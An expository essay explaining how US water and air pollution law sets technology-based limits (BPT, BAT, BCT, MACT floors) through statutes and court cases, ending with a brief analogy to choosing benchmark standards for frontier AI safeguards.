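# Best-performer and average-of-best technology standards in US pollution law, and which suits frontier AI safeguards

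## Standards based on what control technology can achieve

A technology-based standard is a legal limit on pollution that regulators set according to what known control methods can achieve, rather than how much harm the pollution does. Many US federal limits on industrial pollution are technology-based. The two main statutes are the Clean Water Act, which Congress put into its modern form in 1972, and the Clean Air Act, whose rules for toxic air pollutants Congress rewrote in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes national limits under both. It collects data on how much pollution an industry's plants release, how they control it and what the control costs, and then sets a level that the data show is attainable.

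The alternative to a technology standard is a harm-based limit. The regulator decides how much of a substance people or fish can tolerate, works out how much reaches them from each plant, and sets each plant's allowance to match. In principle this targets pollution better, because it demands most where pollution does most damage. Congress tried this approach first for both water and toxic air pollutants, but it stalled in both fields, largely because regulators could seldom prove enough about the risks to act.

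### Water: the search for a precise link

Under the Water Quality Act of 1965, each state set standards for its interstate waters, limiting pollutants to concentrations that left the water fit for drinking, fishing, farming or industry. A factory could discharge as much as it liked so long as the water stayed within the standard. Van Putten and Jackson (1986) explain in *The Dilution of the Clean Water Act* that before limiting any one factory, a regulator had to know how the pollutant affected that particular body of water and how much of the damage came from that factory rather than its neighbours. The effect depends on local currents and flow and may take years to show. Such data cost a great deal and were hard to interpret, and even with good data, regulators still had to decide which effects justified a limit.

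The Congressional Record's *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971* (1971) includes a speech on the results of the existing law by Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, a principal author of the new one. More than four years after the deadline, only 27 of 54 states and other jurisdictions had fully approved standards. The federal enforcement procedure, which dated from 1948, had brought one case to court in more than two decades. The city in that case built a sewage plant, but within two years the plant was treating only half the city's sewage. Government auditors checked state permit files on 80 industrial plants along the Mississippi and found figures for the amount of waste in only 52 of them. Muskie's committee proposed to limit the discharge itself. The regulator could then require the best control technology and "need not search for a precise link between pollution and water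 quality." Muskie also quoted a law professor, William Rodgers, who looked forward to the end of two-million-dollar studies proving that pulp-mill waste harms oysters.

According to Coplan, in *Technology-based standards*, the House of Representatives mostly preferred to keep a state-led system based on water quality, and its compromise with the Senate used both methods. Resources' *New legislation for water quality*, an account from the time, reported that some people thought technology-based standards questionable. Their worry has some force, because a limit that ignores the receiving water can make a plant pay for treatment that does the river little good. Congress's answer in the 1972 law was partly one of principle. Van Putten and Jackson explain that Congress now treated every discharge as unacceptable, to be stopped as soon as control was technically and economically feasible, and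 set a goal of ending all discharges by 1985. The country missed that goal, but on this premise regulators no longer had to decide how much pollution was too much before requiring less of it.

Congress did leave one harm-based programme in the 1972 law, for toxic water pollutants, but it stalled too. Reed (1982) recounts its history in *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray as Congress Prepares for Debate*. EPA was supposed to set limits based on how poisonous and persistent each substance was, but made little progress. Environmental groups began suing in 1973, and in 1976 they and EPA agreed on technology-based limits instead, covering 65 pollutants and 21 industries. Congress wrote the core of the settlement into law in 1977. These limits were still hard to set. EPA's head, Douglas Costle, told a House subcommittee in 1980 that for many industries the agency lacked technical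 and economic records, adequate methods for measuring toxic substances, and long-term data on how well treatment worked. With technology-based rules, the regulator doesn't have to prove harm, but someone still has to measure how well the technology performs.

### Air: no safe dose

For toxic air pollutants, the 1970 Clean Air Act told EPA to list hazardous substances and then set limits giving "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health." Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, trace how this instruction blocked the programme. EPA's method for estimating cancer risk assumed that a carcinogen has no safe dose unless there was strong evidence otherwise, so the only safe limit was zero. No head of the agency wanted to impose that limit, and the statute did not expressly allow EPA to consider cost. Industry was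 likely to challenge any strict rule in court, so the agency prepared ever more elaborate studies and missed the six-month deadlines that followed a listing.

EPA could avoid all this by not listing a substance. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, an article from 1986, reports that environmental groups had offered to accept standards based on the best available technology, in place of zero risk, if EPA listed many more pollutants. Neither EPA nor Congress took up the offer. In 1987 a federal appeals court tried to resolve the problem in a case about vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used in making plastics. EPA had taken cost and feasibility into account, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that only health should count. The court told EPA to decide first what risk is acceptable on health grounds alone, and then to add a margin of safety, when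 it could consider cost and technology. As Wichers and colleagues point out, the court left the hardest question open because it did not define an acceptable risk.

In the twenty years to 1990, EPA listed eight pollutants and finished standards for seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* puts industry's releases of toxic air pollutants at the time at more than 2.7 billion pounds a year. Congress then enacted something close to the trade it had earlier passed over. The 1990 amendments listed 189 pollutants by statute and directed EPA to set technology-based standards for the industries that emit them. EPA has since issued standards for well over 100 groups of sources. That count shows that the agency could now act, though it is little evidence of how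 much cleaner the air became.

EPA still considers harm under the air law, mostly after the technology-based standard is in force. Within eight years, it must check once whether the remaining risk is too high. For carcinogens, the Congressional Research Service explains, EPA must eliminate risks above 1 in 10,000, may leave alone those below 1 in a million, and has discretion in between. EPA may also set a health-based limit from the start where science has established a safe threshold. It tried this for acid gases from brick and ceramics kilns, having concluded that the gases pose no cancer risk. In *Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw), the court found that EPA was relying on a lack of significant studies, and sent the rule back.

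### Sources, categories and results

The law regulates sources of pollution. The Clean Water Act's section on new plants defines a source as any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that discharges pollutants or may do so. The Clean Air Act also sorts sources by size. A major source emits at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several together, as many oil refineries do. A smaller source, such as a filling station, counts as an "area source" and usually faces looser rules.

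EPA sets national limits for categories of similar sources, or for subcategories within them, rather than for each source. The 1972 law listed 27 industries to start with, including pulp mills, feedlots and petroleum refining. The Supreme Court's 1977 opinion in *du Pont v. Train* describes how EPA handled one of them, inorganic chemical manufacturing. A contractor divided the industry into groups, measured current pollution in each and studied the plants with exemplary controls. EPA used the study to decide what each level of technology could achieve, then issued numerical limits for 22 subcategories. Eight chemical companies argued that the law required limits to be set plant by plant, in individual permits. The Court upheld industry-wide limits for existing plants, provided that EPA made some allowance for variations among them.

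These groupings matter because a limit based on existing performance depends on which plants are compared. A small brick kiln grouped with large ones may face a limit that only large kilns have met, whereas in a separate group it would only have to match other small kilns. EPA's brick rule treated large and small tunnel kilns separately. Sources can also move between groups. Since Congress repealed a 2024 EPA rule in 2025, even a major source of the most persistent pollutants, such as mercury, can leave the stricter regime by cutting its emissions below the threshold.

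A technology-based standard normally sets a result that a plant must achieve and lets the plant choose how to achieve it. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency sets limits for water pollution by identifying a model technology and working out what it achieves. A plant that can meet the limit by changing its process need not install the model technology. For air pollution, EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance* explains that the law requires numerical standards wherever feasible, and that sources may then look for the cheapest way to comply. Where a numerical standard is not feasible, EPA can prescribe equipment or work practices, including operator training.

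### Whose performance counts

A legislature that bases its limits on existing practice must still choose a benchmark level, the performance it will hold everyone else to. It can use the best single source. This is the strictest option, but one plant's success may depend partly on conditions that others cannot copy. It can use the average of a leading group, which is less strict but gives better evidence that ordinary firms can meet the limit. Or it can use ordinary good practice, which mainly requires the worst performers to change. Congress never settled on one of these for all purposes.

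The water law first separated its levels by date. Under the U.S. Code's *Effluent limitations* section, existing industrial plants had until 1 July 1977 to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available" (BPT), which EPA has traditionally set at the average of the best plants. By 1983 they were to reach the "best available technology economically achievable" (BAT), which is based on the single best plant. Muskie, presenting the final bill in the Congressional Record's *Amendment of Federal Water Pollution Control Act* (1972), stressed that limits had to be uniform within each category and that EPA should guarantee real progress from one level to the other. The 1983 deadline slipped, eventually to 1989 for some pollutants. Still, the design gave plants that had never had to treat their waste a few years at a level that good plants already met, with notice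 that a stricter one would follow.

The air law mainly distinguishes between new and existing sources. A new major source must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source. For an existing major source, the minimum, known as the MACT floor (from "maximum achievable control technology"), is the average of the top-performing 12 percent in larger categories. The difference makes practical sense because a company can design controls into a new plant but has to fit them around existing equipment in an old one. The water law also has a stricter standard for new plants. For area sources, the air law lets EPA base standards on "generally available" technology, defined by what is on the market and what firms of that kind can afford and operate. This standard is close to ordinary practice and has no minimum like the MACT floor.

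### The backstop for dirty water

A river with many plants on its banks may stay dirty even if every plant meets its technology-based limits. The Clean Water Act therefore keeps a harm-based backstop. The section of the U.S. Code that sets the 1977 deadline also requires "any more stringent limitation" necessary to meet water quality standards. The backstop can only tighten a limit. Reed describes a case in which a state had excused a pulp mill from its BPT limits because the mill's untreated waste had no measurable effect on the water. EPA vetoed the permit and a federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that such exceptions would bring back the ineffective system Congress had abandoned in 1972.

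Using the backstop requires working out how a discharge affects the quality of the water, and in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA must do this. San Francisco's permit had forbidden discharges that brought the water below the standard, but had not told the city how to prevent that. The Court held by five votes to four that EPA may not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the receiving water in this way, according to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes the majority's reason, that determining the necessary steps "is the EPA's responsibility." Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, arguing that a restriction is still a limitation even if the permit holder must find its own way to comply. The backstop survives, but EPA must now do more of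 the analysis before using it.

### The same choice for AI safeguards

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that a model causes serious harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model's files. Several of these companies have published a frontier AI framework, a written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from their models. If a law requires developers to install adequate safeguards, someone has to decide what is adequate. To base that decision on harm, a regulator would need to know how likely a catastrophe is and how much each safeguard reduces the odds, and would probably run into the same difficulty EPA had with vinyl chloride. It is easier to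 find out what other developers already do, though safeguards are harder to measure than pollution. A legislature that bases its standard on existing practice must choose, as Congress had to, between the practice of the best developer, the average of the leaders, and whatever is usual in the industry.

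## Best practicable technology: the average of the best plants

Congress left it to the head of EPA to define BPT in section 301(b)(1)(A) of the Clean Water Act, which contains the 1977 deadline. It gave instructions for doing so in section 304(b)(1). For each category of plants, EPA must work out how far the technology can reduce effluent (the liquid waste a plant discharges), taking a list of factors into account.

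The first factor is the total cost of the technology "in relation to the effluent reduction benefits." The others are the age of the equipment and facilities, the manufacturing process, the engineering of the controls, changes to the process, environmental effects other than on water (including energy use), and anything else EPA thinks appropriate.

These factors differ in legal force. In the leading case, *Weyerhaeuser Company v. Douglas M. Costle* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard paper makers' objections to BPT limits for almost 300 mills. The court called cost and benefit "comparison factors" because Congress required EPA to compare them with each other. It called the rest "consideration factors." EPA must inform itself about these and reach a conclusion, but it may give each whatever weight it likes. Under BAT, the stricter level, even cost is only a consideration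 factor.

The distinction settled one of the paper makers' complaints. Treating the water would use energy and leave large amounts of sludge, and the companies wanted EPA to subtract these harms from the benefits. EPA had estimated that the limits would raise energy use by about 2.4 percent across the industry, and by 18 percent at mills using the sulfite process, the dirtiest way of making pulp. The court held that EPA had done enough by making such estimates and stating its conclusions.

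### Where the average comes from

Neither section mentions an average. The idea comes from the legislative history, the record of what members of Congress said and wrote while passing the law. The Fifth Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989) quotes a passage from that record directing EPA to use "the average of the best performance" by plants of various sizes, ages and processes in each industry.

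EPA adopted this as its own definition in 1974, adding that the average would cover only "performance levels achieved by exemplary plants," not a broad range of plants. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted and relied on the definition in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980). The formula was still in use when the Sixth Circuit upheld limits for offshore oil and gas in *BP Exploration & Oil v. United States EPA* (1995), and EPA still describes it as the traditional approach.

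Because the average is an interpretation of the statute, not part of its text, EPA has some freedom to depart from it. It did so in the paper rule when it estimated how much water a mill should use. Courts had read the legislative history to mean that BPT should rest mainly on end-of-pipe treatment, and that EPA could count on changes inside the plant only if they were already in common use. EPA therefore averaged water use across all the mills in each group, leaving out unusually high and low figures, and found that more than half of the mills it studied already met the figure it chose. The interpretation also leaves open how many plants count as the best.

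### From plant data to a limit

EPA first divides an industry into groups. The paper rule had 16 subcategories and 66 subdivisions, roughly one set of limits for every five mills. EPA then picks a model technology for each group and collects discharge data from plants that use it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *PPG Industries, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1990), a brief defending EPA's limits for makers of organic chemicals, plastics and synthetic fibres, explains the remaining steps.

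EPA first edits the data, removing plants that perform inadequately and figures it can't use. From what is left it calculates a long-term average for each pollutant. It then multiplies this average by a variability factor, a number greater than one that allows for the ups and downs of a well-run plant:

limit = long-term average × variability factor

Each pollutant has one factor that sets the daily limit and another that sets the limit on the monthly average. Suppose good plants average 20 milligrams of a pollutant per litre of wastewater, and the factors are 3 for a day and 1.5 for a month. A plant may then discharge up to 60 milligrams per litre on any one day, as long as its average for the month stays at or below 30. EPA expects plants to design their treatment to average 20 milligrams per litre.

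EPA finds the factors by fitting a statistical curve to the data. It sets the daily factor at the 99th percentile, the level that 99 percent of a well-run plant's daily discharges should stay below, and the monthly factor at the 95th. In the organic chemicals rule, which included BAT limits for toxic pollutants, the factors ranged from 1.22 to 15.7. Two pollutants with the same average may therefore have very different limits if one fluctuates more.

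A limit on concentration alone would let a paper mill comply by diluting its wastewater, so EPA wrote the limits for paper mills in pounds of pollutant per ton of product. It calculated them by multiplying the gallons of water a mill normally uses per ton by the pounds of pollutant in each gallon after treatment. A mill may use more water than normal, but it then has to treat the water more thoroughly.

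The paper makers objected that even a good mill would sometimes exceed a limit set at the 99th percentile, and they wanted a rule excusing such days. The D.C. Circuit refused to require one. The court reasoned that if EPA excused four bad days a year, for example, every mill could dump its waste on four days, while a more careful rule would turn each enforcement case into an inquiry into what had gone wrong inside the plant. It preferred a simple numerical limit, with EPA deciding when not to prosecute. In 1979 EPA gave plants a formal defence for discharges they could not have controlled.

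### When the whole industry does badly

An average of the best plants makes a weak standard if even the best plants control pollution poorly. This can happen in any field that has never faced much pressure to improve, perhaps including frontier AI. When Senator Muskie presented the final bill, he said that where an industry's practices were "uniformly inadequate," EPA should require better control than any plant then had, provided that the technology could be applied in practice.

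EPA used this exception for leather tanning in 1974, and the Fourth Circuit reviewed the rule in *Tanners' Council of America, Inc. v. Russell E. Train* (1976). EPA had concluded that there were no exemplary tanneries because, in its view, they ran their treatment systems badly. It therefore based the limits on data from meat-packing plants. Commenters on the proposal pointed out that the two industries' wastes were different. EPA agreed that tannery waste contains more fibrous, insoluble matter, which makes biological treatment less effective, and it loosened the limits. For one large group of processes, it raised the limit on biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of how much oxygen the waste uses up as it decays, from 2.7 to 4.0 kilograms per tonne of hide. Its only explanation for the new limits was that they were more practicable.

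The court deferred to EPA on whether the industry's pollution control was inadequate, because it considered the question "almost entirely judgmental." New York State's environmental department and a federal advisory committee both believed that several tanneries were already doing as well as their waste allowed.

The court was much stricter about whether tanneries could meet the limits. To base a limit on another industry's technology, EPA had to show that the technology was available there and could be transferred, and then reasonably predict that it would remove enough pollution to meet the limit. A few tanneries met the limits for some pollutants, but none met them all. EPA had no data behind its revised numbers, which the court called "guesswork," and it had not properly allowed for cold weather, which slows the bacteria that break down the waste. The court sent the limits back. EPA (1982)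 set out new ones after a study of 158 facilities, more than five years after the deadline for tanneries to comply.

The Second Circuit upheld a similar rule for cane sugar refineries in *California & Hawaiian Sugar Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977). EPA had based BPT on activated sludge, a treatment in which bacteria digest the waste while air passes through it. No cane sugar refiner used it, but EPA had results from small-scale tests, from potato, citrus and beet sugar plants, whose wastes are also rich in sugars or starch, and from city sewage works that took in refinery water. None of this exactly matched a refinery, and the court didn't require an exact match. EPA had relaxed these limits too after hearing from the industry, raising the BOD limit from 30 to 60 milligrams per litre. This time the court accepted the change as an allowance for the difficulty of adapting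 a technology to a new industry, because there was evidence for the technology itself.

The two cases are fairly easy to reconcile. EPA may require more than any plant in an industry has achieved, and courts seldom question its view that the industry is performing poorly. But EPA needs evidence that the higher level is attainable, and if the industry can't supply it, the agency has to find something comparable elsewhere. The exception may also have allowed BPT to become more demanding over time. Reed noted in *New BAT Standards* (1983) that some of EPA's newer BPT limits relied on technology too advanced to have counted as practicable in 1972.

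### How far cost counts

Muskie also said that EPA should decline to require a technology only where the extra reduction in pollution was "wholly out of proportion" to the extra cost. Courts call this a limited balancing test, and in practice it is lenient toward EPA.

In the paper case, EPA put the industry's cost at $1.6 billion. It expected eight of 270 mills to close and 1,800 of the industry's 120,000 workers to lose their jobs. It weighed this against a cut in BOD of 5,000 tons a day. The paper makers did not dispute the balance for the industry as a whole, but the sulfite mills argued that EPA should have assessed each stage of treatment separately. This was reasonable, because the first stages usually cost the least per pound removed, so the overall figure can look good even when the last stage is very poor value. Muskie's reference to an "additional degree" of reduction seemed to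 support them.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held that EPA need not do this analysis itself, because it would slow the agency down. If an industry submits one, EPA should examine it. The mills had submitted one, but it did little to help their case. Their last and most expensive stage cost less than 15 cents per pound of BOD removed, below the average cost in most other parts of the industry. One mill submitted a figure of 65 cents, about four times the average for its group, but the court doubted that even this cost was wholly out of proportion.

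The Fifth Circuit took the same view of the organic chemicals rule. Manufacturers were spending 38 cents a pound to remove ordinary pollutants such as BOD and suspended solids, and the new limits would remove another 108 million pounds a year at 71 cents a pound. The manufacturers wanted EPA to stop at the "knee of the curve," where the cost of removing another pound begins to climb steeply. The court found no such test in the statute for BPT and left EPA to decide where returns diminish too far.

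The paper makers did win on one point, when the court sent back the BOD limit for mills making one grade of pulp. EPA had relied on hidden assumptions that the mills had no chance to comment on and that EPA later admitted were wrong. EPA can require a good deal of spending under BPT, but it has to explain how it set the limits.

### Why the river does not count

Some of the mills that discharged into the Pacific Ocean or Puget Sound argued that it was common sense to let such large bodies of water dilute the waste, and that they should not have to spend heavily on treatment that would make little difference. EPA answered that waste can harm even large bodies of water, and that Congress had ruled out the argument anyway.

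The D.C. Circuit agreed with EPA. Congress had deliberately stopped regulating by the condition of the water, an approach under which the paper industry had escaped control. The BPT section asked EPA to weigh the benefits of reducing effluent, so a ton of waste kept out of the water counts the same whether the plant is on a small stream or an ocean. Congress also wanted uniform national limits so that states could not attract factories by offering laxer ones.

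The court had one piece of direct evidence about what would happen if limits depended on the receiving water. In 1972 Congress had allowed looser limits on heat where the water could absorb it. Five years later, a Senate committee found that heat had become "an unregulated pollutant." At about that time, paper industry representatives asked Congress to let limits on other discharges depend on the condition of the water too. Congress largely declined, making an exception only for publicly owned treatment plants.

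EPA applied the same principle to individual plants seeking an exemption. Its *Steam Electric Power Generating Point Source Category; Amendment to BPT Variance Clause* (1980) specified that a power plant's effect on the water it discharged into was not relevant to whether it could get an exemption.

### Plants that cannot pay

A plant can get an exemption from BPT, known as a variance, if its equipment, process or similar factors are "fundamentally different" from those EPA considered when it set the limit. Variances provide the allowance for differences among plants that the Supreme Court had required in *du Pont v. Train*. Producers of coal and crushed stone wanted variances to cover firms that could not afford to comply, and an appeals court agreed.

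In *National Crushed Stone* the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Congress had written a variance based on a firm's means into the law for BAT, but not for BPT, and the Court thought there was a good reason for the difference. BAT requires the most a plant can afford, so the firm's means matter. BPT is a minimum that good plants already meet, and its purpose is to make the worst performers improve or close. If the poorest firms could stay below that minimum, the practices that EPA had rejected would continue.

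The Court also pointed out that EPA compares costs and benefits when it sets a limit, and that an owner's lack of money does not alter that comparison. If a plant's costs are far outside the range EPA considered, the comparison may not hold for that plant, and it can seek a variance whatever its owner's finances.

This was harsh on small firms, and Congress knew it would be. A government report had predicted that the first round of limits would close 200 to 300 plants. Congress offered small businesses cheap loans to pay for controls. It also let EPA investigate when a company blamed the rules for a closure or lost jobs, partly to stop companies from using empty threats to get the limits relaxed.

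### The argument for an average, and who chooses the best

The case for this benchmark begins with the premise that plants can do what similar plants already do, so the regulator doesn't have to forecast what technology might achieve. When the paper makers challenged the limits on suspended solids, they admitted that ten of the 32 mills in the group they had picked as an example already met every limit. They complained that these mills had installed advanced controls only because of strict state and local rules. The D.C. Circuit replied that the mills were plainly capable of meeting the limits, whatever their reasons. This is right about feasibility, but it doesn't show that the controls were worth their cost, which EPA has to establish separately.

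A second premise is that one plant may do well by luck, because it has unusually treatable waste, a warm climate or newer equipment. If several plants of different ages and sizes all do well, luck is a much less likely explanation. Finally, the average must leave out the ordinary and poor plants, because a limit that everyone already meets would not reduce pollution. Together, these premises support a limit that is demanding for lagging plants and based on fairly good evidence.

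The argument is weaker if the plants are not really alike, which is why the subcategories matter so much. Also, unless all the exemplary plants perform equally well, some of them must discharge more than the group's average. The variability factor gives these plants some room, but not all of the best plants have quite reached a limit set at their average. A plant that does well on one pollutant also may not do well on the others, as the tanneries showed.

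A more serious objection is that EPA chooses which plants count as best. In the organic chemicals rule, EPA used data from 71 of 99 plants, and the Natural Resources Defense Council asked how 72 percent of a group could be the best. The Fifth Circuit answered that EPA had already narrowed the industry's 304 plants that discharged directly into the water to the 99 using its model treatment. The 71 plants were about 23 percent of the 304.

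The court's answer is only partly convincing. EPA made the first cut by type of treatment, not by results, so that cut works only if the 205 plants left out were generally worse. The second cut was mild. Plants had to remove 95 percent of BOD and meet a concentration limit of 40 milligrams per litre, while the median for the 99 was 95.8 percent and 29 milligrams. A tougher cut would have produced a stricter limit, and the court would apparently have accepted that too.

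EPA has discretion over how many plants it treats as exemplary. It chose 71 chemical plants but no tanneries, and judges upheld its selection in both cases. They checked whether EPA had given reasons and whether the evidence showed that plants could meet the limit. Congress later removed much of this discretion for toxic air pollutants by writing a fixed share, the top 12 percent, into the law.

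## Best available technology: the single best plant

BAT, the Clean Water Act's stricter level, gives EPA at least as much discretion as BPT does, though its benchmark sounds more exact. Section 301(b)(2) requires existing plants to apply the "best available technology economically achievable" for their category. The limits must result in "reasonable further progress" toward the national goal of ending all discharges. If EPA finds that the plants in a category can stop discharging and can afford to do so, the limit must be zero.

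Section 304(b)(2) lists the factors EPA must take into account. They match the BPT list except on cost, where the BAT list includes only "the cost of achieving such effluent reduction" and no comparison with the benefits.

These national limits bind a plant only once a regulator writes them into its discharge permit, which lasts at most five years, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *Texas Oil & Gas Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1998). Where EPA has set no national limit, the permit writer decides what BAT requires, using "best professional judgment."

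### What counts as the best

The phrase "the single best-performing plant in an industrial field" comes from *Chemical Manufacturers Association*, the Fifth Circuit's 1989 decision on the organic chemicals rule. The court concluded that Congress wanted BAT limits to rest on that plant, and it has repeated this in later cases. The Fourth Circuit had already taken a similar view in *Kennecott v. EPA* (1985). Relying on the legislative history, it held that BAT is based on the "optimally operating plant" rather than the average one. The statute itself doesn't mention a single best plant, and its BPT section doesn't mention an average.

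In practice, EPA picks a model technology and calculates the BAT limit from data on a number of plants that use it, much as it does for BPT. If EPA took the single-best-plant standard literally, it would find the plant with the lowest discharge and hold every other plant to its results, which would make BAT easy to calculate.

The Sixth Circuit's *BP Exploration & Oil, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) describes how EPA did this for offshore oil and gas platforms. EPA took the median discharge figure from 83 platforms, then allowed for variability as it had in the organic chemicals rule. By EPA's estimate, 60 percent of the platforms already met the resulting limit, so it did not reflect the performance of a single best plant.

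The Sixth Circuit also rejected an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) that BAT must follow the best single performer in an industry. The court reasoned that the "best" technology need not be the one that removes the most pollution, because EPA must also consider cost, energy and other factors.

The two courts disagree less than this suggests. In the Fifth Circuit's *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2019), environmental groups argued that EPA had to require a better treatment simply because power plants could install and afford it. The court rejected this argument because EPA has "considerable discretion" in weighing the factors. Both courts' decisions fit a weaker rule, in which EPA starts from the best plant and needs a statutory reason to require less than that plant achieves.

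### Pilot plants and borrowed technology

EPA may also require better performance than any existing plant achieves. The Sixth Circuit, following an earlier decision by the Ninth, described BAT as "at a minimum" the best economically achievable performance in the category. The names of the two levels support this reading, because Congress described BPT as technology "currently available" but left out "currently" when it named BAT.

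EPA can base a limit on a pilot plant, a small installation for testing a process before building it at full size. In *Kennecott* the Fourth Circuit wrote of "the pilot plant which acts as a beacon to show what is possible." EPA can also borrow a technology from another industry if it meets the conditions the same court had set for tanneries under BPT.

The main restraint on EPA is its need for evidence. In 1980 the Ninth Circuit sent back limits for fish processors because EPA had relied on a study that did not show that the required technology worked. A pilot plant is weaker evidence than a full-scale one because it may run for a few months under close supervision, on waste that varies less than a working factory's. EPA can allow for this by setting a looser limit, as it did for sugar refineries, but it still has to show that the technology works.

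If EPA could consider only the controls an industry already uses, BAT would give firms in a poorly performing industry no reason to improve, since a better result would only make everyone's limit stricter. That would defeat the purpose of BAT, which courts often call "technology-forcing" because Congress meant it to press industries to develop better controls.

### What an industry can afford

"Economically achievable" refers to the category or subcategory as a whole, so a limit can be lawful even if some firms can't survive it. When EPA banned waste water discharges from most coastal oil and gas wells, its more pessimistic estimate was that up to 94 wells might shut in the first year, about 2 percent of those along the Gulf of Mexico, and up to four firms might fail. EPA still considered the ban achievable, and the Fifth Circuit upheld it.

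EPA doesn't have to show that the benefits of a BAT standard justify its cost. The Texas operators who challenged the ban attacked the study EPA had used to estimate how much pollution the rule would prevent, which covered ten facilities, nine of which did not discharge the water. The court said it did not need to decide whether the study was sound, because benefits are not part of the BAT decision. The judges noted that pumping waste water underground costs the same whether it keeps three million pounds of pollutants out of the water each year or three pounds. Costs may be "significantly disproportionate" to benefits as long as the industry can bear them.

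This rule makes sense given Congress's premise in 1972 that every discharge should eventually stop, though it would be odd for a legislature that wanted the most environmental improvement for each dollar. It also means EPA doesn't have to put a value on cleaner water, but an industry may have to spend heavily for a small gain.

It is less clear whether EPA may choose to compare costs and benefits. The Sixth Circuit allowed EPA to balance the two when the agency chose a weaker technology for offshore platforms. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in a 2009 case about a different standard for power plants' cooling water, and the Fifth Circuit still described it as open in 2019.

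Factors other than cost can also justify a weaker limit. In the offshore rule, EPA found that every platform could afford to take its drilling waste ashore by barge, at a total cost of about $19 million. But it required this only within three nautical miles of the coast in the Gulf and off California. Farther out, it was worried about a shortage of landfill space in the Gulf and about air pollution off California.

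### The 1977 amendments and the cost test for conventional pollutants

The original deadlines, 1977 for BPT and 1983 for BAT, applied regardless of what a plant discharged. In 1977 Congress moved the BAT deadline to 1984 for listed toxic pollutants and to 1987 for some others. Congress later extended it to 31 March 1989. Industry was supposed to meet the limits by these deadlines, but EPA often had not written them by then. For example, it did not issue BAT limits for offshore platforms until 1993.

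The 1977 amendments also moved conventional pollutants from BAT to a separate standard, "best conventional pollutant control technology" (BCT). These pollutants include BOD, suspended solids, acidity, faecal bacteria, and oil and grease. Congress kept BAT for toxic substances and for other pollutants that it did not consider conventional. The Sixth Circuit said Congress wanted to avoid "technology for technology's sake." The effects of conventional pollutants were fairly well understood, and Congress was concerned that BAT would make plants pay for unnecessary treatment.

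A BCT limit has to pass two cost tests. One compares the cost of removing the pollution at the industrial plant with what public sewage works pay to remove the same kinds of pollutant. The other compares the new step with the one before it:

cost per pound of going from BPT to BCT ÷ cost per pound of reaching BPT < 1.29

If an industry spent $1.00 for each pound of pollutant it removed to reach BPT, the next step must cost less than $1.29 a pound. For the offshore drilling waste, companies found that EPA had wrongly counted the cost of switching from diesel to mineral oil as a BPT cost. EPA conceded the mistake, but the corrected ratio was 1.239, so the limit still passed the test.

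Congress left a cost comparison out of BAT but restored it for ordinary pollutants with BCT. It also made the comparison stricter than the one under BPT, because a BCT limit fails if it misses a numerical threshold by any amount.

The division between the two kinds of pollutant is not strict. Oil and grease are conventional pollutants, and in the offshore rule EPA set their BCT limit at the existing BPT level, a monthly average of 48 milligrams per litre. But EPA also limited them to 29 milligrams per litre under BAT, as an indicator of the toxic substances that come with them. Platforms had to meet the stricter limit, so the more lenient treatment of costs for conventional pollutants made no difference to them.

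### Two rules for the same waste

EPA's rules for produced water show how much BAT can differ for the same waste. Produced water is the salty water that comes up a well with oil and gas. It contains oil, grease and toxic substances such as benzene. A company can treat and discharge it, or reinject it, which means pumping it back underground so that none of it reaches the sea. EPA chose treatment for offshore platforms in 1993 and reinjection for most coastal wells in 1996. Appeals courts upheld both decisions.

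For the 2,550 offshore structures, EPA based BAT on improved gas flotation. Gas flotation forces small gas bubbles through the water, which attach to drops of oil and carry them to the surface for skimming. The improvement came from better maintenance, more attention from operators and chemical treatment beforehand. EPA limited oil and grease to 42 milligrams per litre on any one day and 29 as a monthly average.

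Industry accepted the technology but objected to the numerical limits. It argued that flotation could not remove dissolved oil, which EPA's measuring method counted. EPA estimated from a study of ten platforms that flotation removed between 58 and 98 percent of this oil. The Sixth Circuit accepted EPA's data as reasonable despite contrary evidence.

NRDC wanted reinjection. EPA conceded that it might be feasible, and never conclusively found that the industry could not afford it. It rejected reinjection because several disadvantages added up:

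- The cost would exceed several billion dollars.
- At existing platforms in the Gulf and Alaska, the pumps would use energy equal to 977,000 barrels of oil a year and add 1,041 tons of air pollutants.
- Oil and gas production would fall by about 1 percent.
- Southern California's air was already so dirty that EPA ruled out reinjection there altogether.

The court held that EPA could give these factors the weight it had, and that NRDC's disagreement was about policy.

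For the 876 coastal facilities, most of which stood on wetlands or in shallow water, EPA made reinjection the model technology and set the limit at zero. At least 62 percent of facilities along the Gulf had already stopped discharging produced water, and by January 1997 other rules would bar all but 14 facilities in the country from discharging it. Eight of those 14 were in Cook Inlet, Alaska.

Part of this progress came from regulators. In 1995 EPA's regional office had banned these discharges in Texas and Louisiana through a general permit, and Louisiana had tightened its own rules. Using compliance with its own permit as evidence that everyone could comply would have been somewhat circular, so EPA ran a second analysis that assumed 164 facilities in the two states were exempt from the earlier rules. That analysis produced the estimate of up to 94 well closures, and EPA reached the same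 conclusion.

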